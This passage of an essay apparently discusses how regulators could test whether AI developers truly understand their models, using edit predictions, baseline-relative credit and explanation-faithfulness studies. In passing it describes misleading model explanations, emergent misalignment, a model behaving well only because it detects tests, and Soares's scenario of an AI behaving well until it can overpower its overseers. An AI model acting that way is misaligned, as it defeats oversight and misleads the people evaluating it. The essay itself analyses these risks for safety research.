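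Hubinger's second shortcut would also be harder to use. Two networks that start from different random numbers usually don't put the same function in the same place, so removing a head from one network reveals little about the head in the same position in the other. But a developer could run thousands of edits on its own model and train a program on the results to predict the effects of new edits. That would again be extrapolation from past measurements, with edits in place of compute. To prevent it, testers would have to choose kinds of edits that the developer had not tried.

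The test might also be unfairly hard. A developer may understand a network well and still be unable to predict the effect of a random edit, because an edited network is often in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there may depend on details that don't otherwise matter. It would be fairer to use edits for which the developer's explanation implies a clear result. If the developer claims that a certain group of attention heads is responsible for refusing dangerous requests, it should be able to predict how switching them off will affect refusals, and which other behaviours will stay the same.

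That last requirement matters because a vague explanation can be hard to refute. Hubinger makes this complaint about causal scrubbing, a method for checking which parts of a network matter to a behaviour. Roughly, researchers scramble the parts that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the behaviour survives. The claim that the entire network matters would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to scramble. Someone who had to predict the effect of each edit could not get by with that answer. (Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have tried to fix causal scrubbing itself by penalising explanations that involve more of the network.)

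Hubinger also proposed a test that changes the training data instead of the finished network. When testers find a fault, the developer could fix it only by removing data. Adding examples of correct behaviour can suppress a fault without anyone knowing its source, but to fix it by removal the developer has to know which data caused it. Hubinger accepts that retraining a leading model for every fault would cost far too much, so the test would need a cheaper approximation. The test does address the kind of dependence on training data that researchers saw in emergent misalignment, where the apparent reason for writing insecure code determined whether the wider misbehaviour appeared.

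### Surprising results and a baseline to beat

Most results are unsurprising, so a developer can build a good record by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. A regulator could address this by comparing each forecast with one from people who know much less. Chan suggests a control group whose members know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. Scaling laws use the same information, so the group would in effect provide a curve-fit baseline.

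One simple way to award credit is

credit = log(probability that the developer gave to the actual result / probability that the control group gave to it)

The credit is zero if the two agree and negative if the control group did better. The surprising result in the invented example below could be something like emergent misalignment.

| | Developer's probability | Control group's probability | Credit if it happens | Credit if it doesn't |
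|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Surprising result | 60% | 5% | 2.48 | −0.86 |

The developer would need to predict about 46 ordinary results correctly to earn as much credit as it gets for predicting the surprising one. Predicting surprises at random wouldn't help, because the developer loses credit whenever one fails to happen. Finding enough surprises is the harder problem. Testers could run new fine-tuning experiments, keep the results secret and ask the developer to predict them from a description of the training data. A regulator that wanted twenty surprising results might have to run hundreds of experiments.

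Research on explanations already uses baselines in this way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a slightly different question. They calculated

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers predict a model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time without its explanation and 85% with it, the explanation provides 25% of the possible improvement. By this measure, the gain was between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its workings that outsiders lack.

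The method also identifies explanations that sound good but mislead. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, saying it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

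Explanations seem to help less with the unusual behaviour that matters most for safety. While Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions about structured records, such as whether a patient had heart disease, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. It compared observers who saw an explanation with those who saw only the transcript. The original models' explanations gave no advantage. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

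A baseline is useful only if it is the best forecast anyone can make without understanding the model. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast benchmark scores, and its average error was 44% lower than an S-curve's, although nobody knows how the network works. A developer who beat a simple curve by the same margin might have understood the model, or might just have had a better black-box method. The control group should therefore have the best forecasting programs available, and perhaps the developer's own test data.

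A very strong baseline leaves little room to improve. If the control group is right about 98% of 300 questions, a developer who gets three more right has achieved half of the possible gain, but three questions could easily be luck. Mayne and colleagues note the same instability in their measure. Questions with surprising results also help here, because the control group does badly on them.

### Whether safety needs more than reliable prediction

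Someone could object that regulators should stop trying to measure understanding. Instrumentalism is the philosophical view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe what is really going on. Applied to AI, it implies that a developer who can reliably predict how often a model will cause harm knows all that safety requires. Medicine offers some support for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works, and doctors reasonably prescribe drugs on that basis. Chan's suggestion that a developer might simply run more tests is similar.

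The instrumentalist is right about any case that resembles the ones already tested. If a model will always answer the same kinds of question from the same kinds of user, testing it on a large enough random sample of those questions will give its failure rate, and an explanation of the failures is useful but not necessary. Turner's and Hubinger's concerns about shortcuts also matter less here, since a shortcut that predicts well is just an easier way to get the answer.

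Tests of a model support reliable predictions only about situations like those in the tests, just as a drug trial supports predictions about patients like those in the trial. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, made this point in 2023 with a story about choosing a dictator. The townspeople let a man called Bob play at being dictator of their town and watch whether he abuses the role. He behaves well, but he knows that they can still beat him up. Once he commands a real army, he has options that he lacked in the town, so his record there is poor evidence of what he will do with them. A highly capable AI could see a similar change in its options when it first became able to overpower the people overseeing it.

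Soares concludes that nobody can safely aim a powerful AI at a goal without a deep understanding of how it works. He thinks researchers could demonstrate this understanding by hand-writing small programs that do part of what a trained model does, or by identifying a model's strange failures before anyone has observed them. The second is a strict test of prediction, because extrapolating from past trends would not reveal the failure. He thinks the field can do very little of this so far. He also doubts that regulators could distinguish developers who understand their models from those who just confidently claim to, which is a reason to want a test with right and wrong answers.

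An instrumentalist can reply that understanding also fails outside the tested range. Newton's mechanics, an example Soares himself uses, was an excellent theory with an enormous record of correct predictions, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. A theory of how a model works could likewise succeed in the laboratory and be wrong about the first situation in which the model had real power.

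This reply shows that understanding doesn't guarantee correct predictions, but a theory can still be a better guide than a fitted curve. Measurements of a spring at small extensions all fit Hooke's law, and extending the line doesn't show where the law will stop being true. Someone who knows what the spring is made of can estimate how far it will stretch before it permanently deforms, and whether heating it would matter. Similarly, a developer who knew that a model's good behaviour depended on a component that detects tests would know that the model might behave differently in deployment, even without any data from deployment. A developer with only a curve would have no reason to expect a change.

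Others think that Soares asks for more understanding than safety requires. To be confident that a model will stay honest in new situations, researchers might need only a theory of which training methods reliably produce honesty, not knowledge of every algorithm inside the model. Engineers can similarly rely on the strength of steel without following each atom. Such a theory would still have to answer Woodward's kind of question by predicting how honesty would change if a developer altered the training data, the rewards or the model's opportunities to deceive. Developers could test most of those predictions on models too weak to be dangerous, but the prediction about a model with real power would still be an extrapolation.
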